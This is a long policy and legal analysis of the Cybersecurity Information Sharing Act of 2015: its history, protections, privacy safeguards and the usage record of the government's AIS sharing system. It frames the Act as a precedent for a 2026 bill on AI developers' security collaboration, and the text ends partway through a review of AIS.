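# The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a Template for Sharing AI Threat Information

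## What is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, and why was it passed?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a United States law that lets companies voluntarily share technical information about cyberattacks with one another and with the federal government. A company that shares on the Act's terms gets protection from lawsuits over the sharing, an exemption from antitrust law, and some assurance that regulators will not use the information against it. Congress passed the law in December 2015 and set it to expire after about ten years.

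The law has since become a model for AI, a field that hardly figured in the 2015 debates. In July 2026, a bipartisan group of two senators and two representatives introduced a bill to give similar antitrust protection to AI developers (companies that train and offer advanced general-purpose AI models) when they work together on security risks. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by supporters of the bill and published in Just Security, describes it as building on the 2015 precedent. Adam Schiff, one of the two senators, had argued for the 2015 Act as a member of the House. How far the precedent applies to AI depends first on what problem Congress was trying to solve in 2015 and how real that problem was.

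Senators and journalists in 2015 called the bill "CISA". Since 2018, "CISA" has also stood for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the Department of Homeland Security that runs the government's side of the sharing. Because "CISA" now usually refers to the agency, the law is best called the 2015 Act.

### Why defenders share

Suppose a bank discovers that malicious software on an employee's computer is sending data to a server at a particular internet address. The bank cuts the connection and passes the address to a second bank, which blocks it at the firewall and searches its records for earlier traffic to it. The block stops attacks from that server, and the search may reveal attackers who are already inside. The 2015 Act calls the address a *cyber threat indicator*, meaning information needed to describe or identify a threat, and the block a *defensive measure*.

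Sharing threat information works only because attackers reuse their tools. Senator Dianne Feinstein, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, said in the debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015) that intruders were using the same methods repeatedly on different targets, and that whoever saw a harmful signature first should tell the others. If warnings force an attacker to use a new server for every victim, the attacker's costs rise. But servers are not hard to replace, so a warning loses value quickly. Much of the argument for a law therefore concerned sharing in "real time", from machine to machine.

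In this example, however, the first bank gains nothing directly from its warning, since the attackers have already hit it. It would also face any legal trouble over the disclosure, even though the benefit goes to the second bank. Unless the first bank expects the second to return the favor, even a modest legal risk may keep it quiet.

Industries had partly addressed this problem long before 2015. In 1998, President Clinton issued a directive calling for information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), which are usually nonprofits through which companies in the same industry pool what they know about threats. A bank that belongs to one has some reason to expect warnings in return for its own. Companies also traded information informally, by telephone and email. The 2015 Act's sponsors argued that existing law kept companies from sharing enough.

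### The legal fears

*Cybersecurity and Information Sharing*, a legal survey that the Congressional Research Service published in March 2015, describes companies' fears about sharing information. It cites a poll of more than 700 information security practitioners, half of whom gave possible liability as the main reason for not joining a sharing program.

Privacy and wiretap laws were the first obstacle to sharing threat information. The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting the contents of electronic messages in transit, and the Stored Communications Act forbids companies that offer email or data storage to the public from disclosing the contents of what they hold. Both laws make an exception for a provider defending its own property, but the exception arguably does not cover disclosing a customer's email to protect somebody else. A server address alone is not the content of a message,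 so the research service thought that one company could probably give it to another safely. It was less clear whether a company could give the address to the government, because the Stored Communications Act also restricts what providers may tell the government about their customers, and lawyers disagreed over whether that restriction covered an attacker's address.

Receiving threat information could also add to a company's legal risk after a breach. Customers may sue a company for negligence, meaning that its failure to take reasonable care harmed them. Such a claim depends partly on whether the company could have foreseen the attack, and a warning in its files is good evidence that it could. On this reasoning, companies had a legal incentive to avoid receiving warnings. The research service considered the risk fairly small in practice, since courts often dismissed such suits when the customers'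 losses were purely financial.

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, especially price fixing, but they judge most exchanges of information by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, and the result depends on the facts of each arrangement. No court had ruled on the sharing of cyber threat information, and a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case collects three times the damage suffered, so a company's lawyer might advise against sharing it.

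Companies had two further worries about sharing information with the government. One was that the information could become public, because public-records laws, chiefly the federal Freedom of Information Act, let people request documents that agencies hold. Exemptions existed for trade secrets and for information about critical infrastructure such as the power grid. But the infrastructure exemption left out many companies and required paperwork that made real-time sharing difficult.

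The other worry, which the research service ranked as perhaps the greatest, was that regulators would use shared information to open investigations or win cases. In 2010, a cyber-intelligence company told the government that LabMD, a medical laboratory in Georgia, had exposed billing information for nearly 9,000 patients, and the Federal Trade Commission used the tip to open an investigation. The case proves that regulators will act on shared information, but not that they punish companies for coming forward, since an outsider had reported LabMD.

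The Congressional Research Service itself described some of these concerns as "more theoretical than actual". Its second *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing* report, a November 2015 comparison of the competing bills, noted that security departments have a tradition of secrecy and that companies' resistance to sharing might not fall by much, whatever Congress did about liability. Liability protection removes a legal obstacle without giving companies a motive to share.

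### CISPA and the antitrust statement of 2014

Congress took several years to act. The Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, or CISPA, would have authorized companies to share threat information with any other entity, including federal agencies. The House passed it in 2012 and again in 2013, but the Senate did not pass it either time. The Obama administration had threatened a veto, in part because it found the privacy safeguards too weak. A broader Senate bill failed in 2012 after two unsuccessful attempts to end debate. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed how much data American intelligence agencies were collecting from technology companies, and the companies became warier of proposals to give the government more.

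With legislation stuck, the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law tried to settle one of the fears themselves. In April 2014 the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* declared that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Bill Baer, in *Assistant Attorney General Bill Baer Speaks at the Pen and Pad Briefing*, called the question "an antitrust no-brainer". The agencies applied the rule of reason and argued that the purpose of such sharing is nearly always to protect networks. They said the information is technical, such as the source address of an attack, which lets the recipient block the traffic. Because it is quite unlike the prices, output figures and business plans that help competitors collude, sharing it is unlikely to raise prices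 or reduce quality. The agencies also cited the only such arrangement the Justice Department had ever reviewed, a proposal by the Electric Power Research Institute in 2000. The department had let it proceed on the understanding that participants would not discuss prices, purchasing or future products.

One reason Congress still legislated is that the agencies' antitrust policy statement does not bind private parties or state governments, which can also bring antitrust suits. The statement also did not clear any particular arrangement in advance, since the agencies conceded that the analysis is "intensely fact-driven". It addressed only one of the five fears, and Braverman (2014), in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, pointed out that it did nothing to reduce liability under privacy laws. Another law firm, Venable, observed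 in *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) that it gave no liability protection or "safe harbor", which was a main reason for business to support legislation in the first place.

The 2015 Act may not have changed much about what antitrust law permitted. The Just Security article acknowledges this, although its authors developed a legislative proposal for AI, advised on the 2026 bill, and had reason to praise the Act as a precedent. The article says the Act added certainty, and an exemption of this kind mainly serves to reassure cautious lawyers. This fits the record, in which the agencies attributed companies' hesitation to legal advice and mentioned no prosecutions.

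### The argument in 2015

Senator Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Feinstein, its vice chairman, brought a new bill through the committee in March 2015 by 14 votes to 1. The committee's accompanying report, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), argues that foreign attackers had moved from theft to destruction, as at Sony Pictures, where they tried to wipe out the company's data. It argues that companies were the victims of these attacks and should not face "costly legal uncertainty" for responding sensibly by monitoring their own networks and warning others. It also argues that the government was keeping too much of what it knew classified. The bill directed the government to share more.

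Burr stressed that participation would be voluntary. He told companies that disliked the bill, speaking on the Senate floor, that they could stay out but should not deprive every other business of the chance to take part. The US Chamber of Commerce supported the bill, as did the editorial pages of the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*, the *Post* on the ground that passing it was "better than doing nothing". The White House announced its support in October, with reservations about how far companies might go in defending their networks.

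Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, cast the only vote against the bill in committee, calling it "a surveillance bill by another name". He objected to three parts of it. The bill defined a threat as anything that "may" harm a network, which invited companies to share information of doubtful relevance. It required companies to remove personal details only if they knew, at the time of sharing, that the details were personal and unrelated to the threat, so a company that did not look closely would have to remove very little. Wyden also wrote that "a corporation's privacy is not more important than an individual's privacy", objecting that the bill let the government use the information it received to pursue individuals for certain crimes unrelated to hacking, while generally barring regulators from using it against the companies that supplied it.

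The committee answered that the bill listed exhaustively what counted as an indicator, and that the list covered attackers' techniques, not their victims' correspondence. It also reported the opposite concern from industry groups, which had warned that even the duty to remove *known* personal details might keep smaller companies from taking part. The two aims do conflict here, since every additional check protects somebody's privacy but makes sharing slower and more expensive.

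Senator Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, voted for the bill but thought it too weak. Her amendment would have required the owners of the most critical infrastructure, about four percent of the total by her estimate, to report successful intrusions. The committee rejected it by 8 votes to 7. In 2022, Congress adopted a similar requirement in a separate law, which makes certain companies report cyber incidents and ransom payments (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026).

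Technology companies were prominent among the bill's opponents, even though it offered them legal protection and required nothing in return. Apple said that security should not come at the expense of its customers' privacy. Senator Richard Durbin also named Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Amazon as opponents. (He included IBM, but it had endorsed the bill, according to the Simons Center's *Senate passes Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2015).) After Edward Snowden's disclosures, these companies had customers to reassure, many of them abroad. Being publicly associated with government data collection could cost them more than the kind of antitrust suit the bill protected them from, which nobody had yet brought.

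On October 27, 2015 the Senate voted on five amendments that would have tightened the bill's rules on privacy or disclosure. All of them failed, by the tallies in Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Tuesday, October 27, 2015* (2015):

| Sponsor | Proposed change | For–against |
|---|---|---|
| Heller | Protect information that a sharer reasonably believes to be personal | 47–49 |
| Wyden | Strengthen the duty to remove personal information before sharing | 41–55 |
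| Coons | Have the Department of Homeland Security remove personal information before passing indicators on | 41–54 |
| Leahy | Delete the new exemption from public-records law | 37–59 |
| Franken | Narrow the definitions of a threat and an indicator | 35–60 |

New America, a think tank that had fought the bill, took comfort in the "narrow margins" of the amendment votes in its statement *Senate Passes Dangerous Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2015). Only Heller's amendment came very close to passing. The Senate then passed the bill by 74 to 21.

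The House had passed two similar bills in April, by 307 to 116 and 355 to 63, and negotiators merged them with the Senate's bill. They put the result, which largely followed the Senate's version, in the spending bill that funded the government for the rest of the fiscal year. Congressional leaders released the text early on December 16. *Massive year-end spending bill includes cybersecurity act* (Abdollah, 2015) reported the reactions that day. Wyden called the new version "even worse". The American Civil Liberties Union complained that Congress had not adopted reforms that would have stopped the recent thefts of data from the health insurer Anthem and the government's Office of Personnel Management. Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, answered that hackers were invading Americans' privacy every day and that critics holding out for a perfect bill had to justify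 doing nothing.

The civil liberties group had identified a weakness in the argument for the bill. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Passes Landmark Cybersecurity Bill* (2015), Burr cited the breaches at the Office of Personnel Management, Target, and Sony as reasons to pass it, but did not explain how shared indicators would have prevented any of them.

Two days after the text appeared, the House approved the package by 316 to 113 and the Senate by 65 to 33 (Nextgov, *Congress passes $1.1T spending bill*, 2015). President Obama signed it the same day. The Senate's 74 to 21 vote in October is the better measure of support for the 2015 Act, because in December members could not vote against the Act without also voting against $1.14 trillion of government funding.

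## What does the Act protect, and on what conditions?

Congress addressed most of the legal fears of 2015 with specific, conditional protections. A company that ignores the conditions commits no offense under the Act, but it loses the protections and is left with the ordinary law that made its lawyers cautious. Those lawyers start with the definitions, because information that does not fit them gets no protection.

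The statute makes up sections 1501 to 1510 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal laws. In 2022 Congress moved the key definitions to section 650 of the same title and left their wording almost unchanged.

### What counts as threat information

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, a *cybersecurity threat* is an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorized effort to undermine the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or of the information in it. The final law kept the word "may", to which Wyden had objected. The definition excludes activity that the First Amendment protects and actions that only violate a consumer's terms of service or software license. Joining a social network under a false name, for example, is not a threat merely because it breaks the network's rules.

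This exclusion is narrower than it looks. Most terms of service also forbid hacking, and hacking remains a threat whatever the contract says about it. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) stresses the word "solely": conduct drops out only if it violates the agreement and does nothing else that meets the definition. (The exclusion matters a good deal for AI developers, who police much misuse through their terms of service.)

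A *cyber threat indicator* is information "necessary to describe or identify" at least one of the following:

- malicious reconnaissance, meaning attempts to probe a system for weak points
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability itself, including odd activity that suggests one exists
- a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
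- malicious command and control, meaning a method of using somebody's system remotely without permission
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of what the attacker took
- any other attribute of a threat, if no other law forbids its disclosure

The word "necessary" is the main limit on what a company may share. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice read the Act as allowing a company to share log entries showing that a certain address has been testing its website for an unpatched flaw. The company may also share malware from its network, or say what type of engineering files the thieves copied, to warn firms with similar files. It may add context, such as how a machine behaved before the attack, if nobody could recognize the attack without it. But the entire hard drive of a hacked computer, or network logs in bulk, would probably not qualify, since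 most of their contents have nothing to do with the intrusion. The company should extract the indicators and send those instead.

A *defensive measure* is an action, device, technique or similar step that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability. Examples include a firewall rule and a signature that lets an intrusion detector recognize a particular phishing campaign. The definition excludes anything that destroys, disables, substantially harms or gives unauthorized access to a system belonging to someone who has not consented. A company may therefore block an attacker's server but may not break into it to delete the stolen files. Congress said in its explanatory statement that it was not authorizing companies to "hack back".

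Finally, the company must act for a *cybersecurity purpose*, which means protecting a system or its information from a threat or vulnerability. Whether sharing a fact meets this test can depend on who sends it to whom. Suppose attackers have inserted malicious code into a software supplier's product. A security researcher who names the supplier to its customers so that they can search their networks has a cybersecurity purpose, but a rival supplier that spreads the name to win those customers does not. The two departments add that publishing a victim's name widely is less likely to qualify than telling the people who can respond to the attack.

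### Authority that overrides other laws

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a private entity monitor its own systems and operate defensive measures on them. It may do the same on other people's systems with their written consent. It may also share indicators and defensive measures with any other company or the federal government, and receive them from either. Each authorization applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

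That phrase resolves the wiretap and privacy problems that worried companies before 2015. The Act defines "monitor" to include acquiring or scanning information as it crosses a network, so a company looking for attacks may read traffic that the Wiretap Act might otherwise have barred it from reading. A provider may also give the government an attacker's address if the address is a cyber threat indicator. Whether the Stored Communications Act allowed this had been in doubt. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice conclude that the 2015 Act "plainly overrides any conflicting Federal criminal and civil laws". It also overrides state laws that restrict the activities it authorizes, including state data privacy laws.

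One of the override's two easily missed limits comes from the last item in the definition of an indicator. Information that fits only that item is not an indicator if another law forbids its disclosure, so the prohibition still applies. The earlier, more specific items have no such condition, so a careful lawyer will try to fit the information under one of them.

The Act's other limit is that it does not alter existing or future agreements between companies, including terms of service. If a supplier shared an indicator after promising a business customer confidentiality, the customer might sue under that promise, while the supplier relied on the Act's protection from lawsuits. Congress did not specify whether the provision preserving contracts or the protection from lawsuits takes precedence.

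The Act's liability protection and antitrust exemption apply only to "private entities." In the U.S. Code, the term covers individuals, companies and nonprofits, as well as state and local governments when they provide utilities such as water or electricity. Other state and local bodies may share under the Act, but without either protection. The Act excludes foreign governments, but foreign corporations can use it unless they qualify as a "foreign power" under intelligence law.

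### Removing personal information

Before sharing an indicator, a company must check for and remove any information that is not directly related to a threat and that the company *knows*, at the time of sharing, to be personal or to identify a specific individual. The company can have a person review each indicator or use software configured to remove such information.

So the standard of knowledge that Wyden attacked became law. But the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice say that sharers must take "affirmative steps" to find personal details, which rules out forwarding everything unread. The departments also list information that is unlikely to bear on a threat, including medical records, personnel files, school transcripts, credit reports and data about children under 13. They urge particular care with the contents of messages between people.

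A company that leaves in personal details it knows to be irrelevant loses its liability protection and the Act's other protections. It does not owe a fine, and the Act gives the person concerned no new right to sue. That person would have to sue under another law, which the company could no longer use the Act to override.

The removal duty mentions only indicators, not defensive measures. The two departments advise treating both alike, partly because a defensive measure often contains an indicator. For example, a rule that blocks a certain email address includes that address.

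Anyone who monitors, shares or receives information under the Act must also protect the indicators and defensive measures against unauthorized access. A recipient must respect any lawful restrictions the sharer places on the use of those indicators and measures. For example, a bank can require a rival to keep a warning within the rival's security department.

### Protection from lawsuits

Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*, "no cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court" against a private entity for monitoring its systems, or for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure, if it does so in accordance with the Act. A court must promptly dismiss such a case.

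An instruction to dismiss protects a company better than an argument it might win after years of litigation. But the words "in accordance with" leave room for dispute. A plaintiff could allege that the company knew her name was in the indicator and that the name had no bearing on the threat. A judge would presumably have to consider that allegation before dismissing the case.

The protection covers monitoring, sharing and receiving, but not operating defensive measures. If a bank's new filter wrongly blocks a customer's payments, the bank can cite its authority to defend its network, but it cannot demand dismissal under this clause. The clause also does not cover the breach that led to the warning. Customers whose data was stolen can still sue over poor security, because their complaint is not about the sharing.

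Congress only partly dealt with the worry that receiving a warning would later help to prove negligence. The Act creates no duty to warn anyone or to act on a warning, but a plaintiff can still argue under ordinary negligence law that a company had the attacker's address in its files and did nothing. An older federal scheme for information about critical infrastructure goes further, because material that a company submits under it cannot be used directly in a civil case without the company's consent. The older scheme does not protect a company from liability for the act of sharing, but the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice note that a company can use both schemes if it meets the requirements of each.

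The two departments discuss the liability clause at length but cite no court ruling on it. They rely on the statute's text and on what Congress wrote when it passed the law. They also say that their guidance has no legal force, so a company that depends on it has only the government's interpretation of the clause.

### The antitrust exemption

A separate provision exempts private entities from antitrust law when they exchange indicators or defensive measures, or help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat, for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption covers federal antitrust law, and state antitrust law to the extent that it is consistent with federal law. It therefore binds private plaintiffs and state enforcers, whom the 2014 policy statement could not bind.

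The antitrust exemption is wider than the liability protection in one respect, because it also covers "assistance". A bank faces no antitrust risk if it sends engineers to help a competitor clean up after an attack. If the engineers damage the competitor's systems, however, the liability protection does not apply, because it covers only monitoring and the exchange of information.

Congress then listed what the exemption does not permit: price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolizing, boycotts, and exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. Security work can lead to a boycott. For example, two banks may tell each other that a supplier's software has a dangerous flaw, but if they then agree not to buy from the supplier, ordinary antitrust law applies again.

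### Records, privilege and regulators

Another group of provisions addresses the fears about publicity and enforcement that arise when companies share information with the government. According to the U.S. Code, indicators and defensive measures that a company shares with the federal government under the Act are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and its state equivalents, and agencies must withhold them. Companies therefore no longer have to rely on the narrower exemption for critical infrastructure.

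Sharing with the federal government also does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of a lawyer's advice. A company can designate what it sends as its own commercial property. Agencies' rules on *ex parte* contacts, which restrict private conversations with officials deciding a matter, do not apply to the sharing.

The Act bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using shared information to regulate "the lawful activities" of a company, including through enforcement actions. An agency with specific authority over the security of information systems may still use the information to write or implement rules on that subject. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice describe the ban as covering enforcement actions against any non-federal entity, but they omit the word "lawful", which makes their paraphrase broader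 than the statute. A regulator that considers weak security itself illegal, as the Federal Trade Commission did in cases like LabMD's, could argue that it was not regulating a lawful activity.

The company could also answer that the Act separately limits federal agencies to a closed list of uses for shared information, which does not include general consumer protection. But the list does include a "cybersecurity purpose", and punishing a company for poor security might count as one. A cautious lawyer would want that settled before the company sent anything damaging.

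The ban applies to the shared information, not the incident. A regulator can still act on the same breach if it learns of it from a customer, a newspaper or a required report. Submitting indicators to the government does not satisfy any reporting requirement.

### A law without a duty to share

The Act does not require companies to share information, and a company incurs no liability for choosing not to. It also does not authorize federal agencies to demand information, make grants or contracts conditional on receiving it, or withhold indicators from companies that contribute none.

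That last restriction protects companies from pressure, but it also bars the government from using an obvious remedy for free riding in its own system, which would be to give less information to companies that don't share any. A company that shares also gains no right to information from the recipient. Industry groups can still set their own membership rules.

After the Act expires, its protections continue to apply to anything a company did under it while it was in force. This rule is in the provision on the Act's effective period, which the U.S. Code prints as section 1510.

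### One phishing email, four channels

The protections differ with the route the information takes. Suppose a bank employee receives an email that appears to come from a supplier and links to a fake login page. The bank's security team now has the attacker's address, the link, the subject line and the employee's name.

The bank must first decide what to remove. The sender's address, the link, the subject line and any attached malware are normally indicators, and the bank may share them even if the address identifies a real person, because they relate directly to the threat. The employee's name usually doesn't relate directly to the threat, so the bank removes it. But if the attackers had taken over the employee's account and were using it to send phishing emails to other firms, those firms would need the exact address, since blocking all mail from a large bank would be impractical. If the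 attackers were targeting particular managers, their identities might help predict the next target, though "senior management" would often be as useful as a list of names.

The bank then chooses where to send the rest. The table compares sending it to a competitor, to an ISAC, through the government's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) system, and by ordinary email to an agency outside the Department of Homeland Security, here the FBI.

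| Protection | Competitor | ISAC | AIS | Email to the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority that overrides conflicting laws | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liability protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only when following up an earlier protected submission |
| Antitrust exemption | Yes | Yes | Yes, for onward sharing among companies | Not relevant, as no other company is involved |
| Exemption from public-records laws | Only if it later reaches a government | Only if it later reaches a government | Yes | Yes |
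| No waiver of legal privilege | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on regulatory use | Only if it later reaches a government | Only if it later reaches a government | Yes | Yes |

The same protections apply whether a bank shares information with a competitor or an ISAC, because the law generally treats an ISAC as another private entity. The rule against waiver of privilege covers only information that goes to the federal government, so a bank that attaches its lawyers' analysis of an attack to a warning for a competitor or an ISAC may lose the right to keep that analysis out of court.

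The law treats every transmission as a separate act of sharing. If the ISAC forwards the warning to the government and carelessly adds irrelevant personal details, the ISAC loses its protection but the bank does not. The bank also stays protected if the ISAC never passes the warning on.

AIS provides the full set of legal protections. To join, a company signs terms of use and connects its equipment to a government server, which exchanges indicators in a standard format with fixed fields. The system checks each submission, removes what does not belong, and sends the result to all participants. It names the source only if the source agrees. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Participant Protections* presents this anonymity as a benefit alongside the legal protections.

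A company that sends CISA (the agency) an ordinary email or fills in its web form gets the same legal treatment as one that uses the automated system, because email and the form also count as the Department of Homeland Security's channel. The sender does not have to invoke the Act or use any special wording.

The same email sent to the FBI keeps the override of other laws, the exemption from public-records laws, the rule on privilege and the limit on regulators, but it lacks liability protection. This is true even if the FBI immediately forwards it to the Department of Homeland Security. To be safe, the bank should submit the indicator to CISA first and then write to the FBI, because the Act protects follow-up communications about an indicator that the company has already shared through a protected channel. The Act also protects a regulated company's communications with its own federal regulator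 about a threat, so the bank could write to its federal banking supervisor without an earlier submission. Even then, the liability protection covers only the indicators and defensive measures in the message.

It is debatable how much the missing protection matters to the bank. The Act still authorizes the bank to share "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which should defeat most claims, and the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice note that reporting a crime to the police generally raises no liability issue. But the Act does not require the court to dismiss the case promptly. Congress seems to have used that difference to steer companies toward a civilian department, while leaving them free to call the FBI as before.

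### Where the information goes

Privacy advocates doubted that routing the information through a civilian agency would make much difference. They argued that companies hold vast amounts of customer information, and that a law overriding the privacy statutes would let some of it reach intelligence and police agencies without a warrant.

The U.S. Code requires the Department of Homeland Security to pass indicators from its real-time channel automatically to the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. These include the parent departments of the National Security Agency (Defense) and the FBI (Justice). The Department of Homeland Security cannot decide by itself to hold an indicator back for a privacy check, because the heads of all the agencies must unanimously agree to any control that might delay or alter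 the flow, and the control must apply to all of them equally. The President may open a second channel at another agency, but not at the Department of Defense, so the military and its intelligence agencies receive indicators but cannot run a channel that collects them.

The agencies may use the information only for these purposes:

- protecting systems and information, and identifying threats (including their source) or vulnerabilities
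- responding to or preventing a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm, including terrorism and weapons of mass destruction
- investigating, prosecuting or preventing serious threats to children, including sexual exploitation
- investigating, prosecuting or preventing crimes that arise from those specific threats of death or harm, as well as fraud, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets

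State and local police who receive indicators may use them for the same purposes. The list of purposes is closed, and words such as "specific" and "serious" rule out a general search for wrongdoing, but the list extends well beyond computer security. An agency that found evidence of a planned bank fraud in an indicator could pursue the suspect, even if the fraud had nothing to do with hacking. Wyden's complaint that the bill protected corporations better than individuals therefore applies to the enacted law too.

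To offset this, the Act sets several safeguards that apply after a company has removed personal details. Agencies must follow guidelines that limit how long they keep indicators, and must destroy personal information they know is unrelated to a permitted use. Before sharing an indicator, a federal agency must check it for personal information, as a company must. An agency that shares someone's details in violation of the Act must notify that person if they are a citizen or otherwise count as a "United States person". The Act also requires sanctions for officials who knowingly break the rules. In AIS, software deletes personal information not directly related to a threat, and people review selected fields to check that the software is working.

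### What the inspectors found

Congress also told the seven agencies' inspectors general, their internal watchdogs, to report jointly on the Act every two years. The *Unclassified Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2021) covers 2019 and 2020. It confirms that the data went where critics had predicted. Five parts of the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, took indicators from AIS, as did the Department of Justice, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not.

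The report contains no evidence of the harm the critics predicted. Officials at all seven agencies told the inspectors that they had received no irrelevant personal information and no notices that a sharer had failed to remove such information. They knew of no adverse effect on anyone's privacy or civil liberties. The inspectors found nothing in their own testing that contradicted these statements.

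Other reviews had similar findings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, concluded in 2018 that the agencies' written policies met all the Act's requirements on removing personal information. According to GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015*, the intelligence community's inspector general found in 2023 that agencies had removed such information before sharing. In November 2025 the Congressional Research Service wrote that recent inspector general reviews had not found personal information shared in violation of the Act.

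This is a good record, partly because the format's fields hold internet addresses and file signatures, which leaves little room for private correspondence. But the evidence is weaker than the agreement among the reviews suggests. Much of it is officials saying they knew of no problem, and some of them lacked the procedures that would have revealed one. The 2021 report found that the Department of Commerce and three parts of the Department of Defense had no guidance on removing irrelevant personal information. Two of those three parts also had no procedure for telling people that their information had been shared.

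It is also easy to share personal information without being "in violation of the Act." If a company does not know that an indicator contains a person's details, or if the details relate directly to the threat, sharing them is lawful and the inspectors have nothing to report. The reviews show that agencies found no improper sharing, but they did not measure how much personal information agencies received lawfully.

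The reports contain even less information about police use. Congress had asked the inspectors to report how many times prosecutors used shared information for the crimes on the list, but the Department of Justice told the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community that it was not tracking the number. For 2019 and 2020, therefore, the reports don't show whether or how often the government used the power that most troubled Wyden.

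The inspectors review only what the executive branch does, so they do not review sharing between companies. When a bank sends an indicator to a competitor or an ISAC, the duty to remove personal information still applies, but no official checks whether the bank has complied, and a person whose name was left in would probably never find out.

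## How much was the Act used, and did the sharing help?

Companies do not have to report what they share with each other under the Act, so the only regular count covers what passes through the government's own system, AIS. Much of the dispute over whether the Act worked has therefore been about AIS, whose record is poor. In the early years almost no participants contributed anything, and later the totals rose and fell with the contributions of one or two large suppliers. Recipients complained throughout that they could not use much of what they received. But AIS is only one of the channels the Act protects, and there is much less evidence about the others.

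### How an indicator travels through AIS

The Department of Homeland Security launched AIS in March 2016, and CISA (the agency) runs it free of charge. The department's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) reviews the system every two years. Its reviews, starting with *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), describe how an indicator moves through the system.

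A bank might want to report the address of a server that is controlling malware on its machines. Its security software writes the address into a file in STIX, a standard language for describing threats. STIX has fields for details such as the type of activity and the sender's confidence that it is malicious. The software then sends the file to CISA's server over an encrypted connection, using a companion standard called TAXII.

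Software at CISA then screens the file for personal information. If an analyst needs to check a field, the system holds back only that field and sends the rest on immediately. CISA also keeps an "allow list" of addresses it knows to be harmless, so that one participant's mistake does not lead many others to block a legitimate site. Since the AIS 2.0 upgrade in March 2022, CISA has added an "opinion score", which shows recipients whether CISA's other sources corroborate the report.

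The system then publishes the indicator, normally without the bank's name, in one or more of three collections. The first goes to federal agencies, and the second, the public collection, is available to all participants. The third, a small one, is for companies that have signed a closer collaboration agreement with CISA. CISA also adds commercial data to the collections, as well as indicators from classified reports after its analysts remove the secret background.

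A recipient's software fetches the new entries and can load them into a firewall or search old logs for them. Many organizations get the same data secondhand, through an ISAC or a commercial security product. The official participant count includes only direct connections, so it understates how many networks AIS reaches.

### Four reviews by the inspector general

The 2020 review covers 2017 and 2018. The inspectors questioned ten federal agencies and seven companies that participated. Eleven of the 17 said the indicators lacked the background needed to decide what to do, and six had to add information from other sources. Five called AIS effective or helpful. Participation had more than doubled since 2016, but nearly all participants only received indicators. Two of 188 contributed any in 2017, and 9 of 252 did in 2018.

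DHS OIG considered this shortage of contributors the main obstacle to better information. Companies had little to gain from contributing. Some participants could not get their file formats to work with the system, and others asked for training in how to send information. CISA had no dedicated staff for AIS, and the program manager spent half her time on AIS in 2017 and a fifth in 2018. CISA accepted all four of the OIG's recommendations and promised, among other things, step-by-step instructions for contributors.

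The second review, DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), covers 2019 and 2020, when participation peaked at 304. The inspectors interviewed three federal agencies and five other participants, and heard much the same complaints about quality. CISA reported that the number of indicators had grown by 162 percent in a year, to about 12 million, but the inspectors could not confirm this. CISA's staff had lost their reporting tool in 2018 because of a staff shortage, so they had no direct access to the databases and had to ask a contractor for totals. They also gave the inspectors two contradictory diagrams of the data flow.

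DHS OIG recommended a formal process for verifying the counts. CISA responded by describing its new opinion score, which rates the quality of individual indicators. DHS OIG rejected this response because a quality score does not produce a reliable total. The 2020 figure therefore remains unverified, although critics of AIS usually cite a steep decline that starts from it.

That decline appeared in the third review, published in September 2024 and covering 2021 and 2022. The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators fell by 93 percent. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, indicators fell mainly because one federal agency had stopped contributing. The agency, which the inspectors did not name, had unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS.

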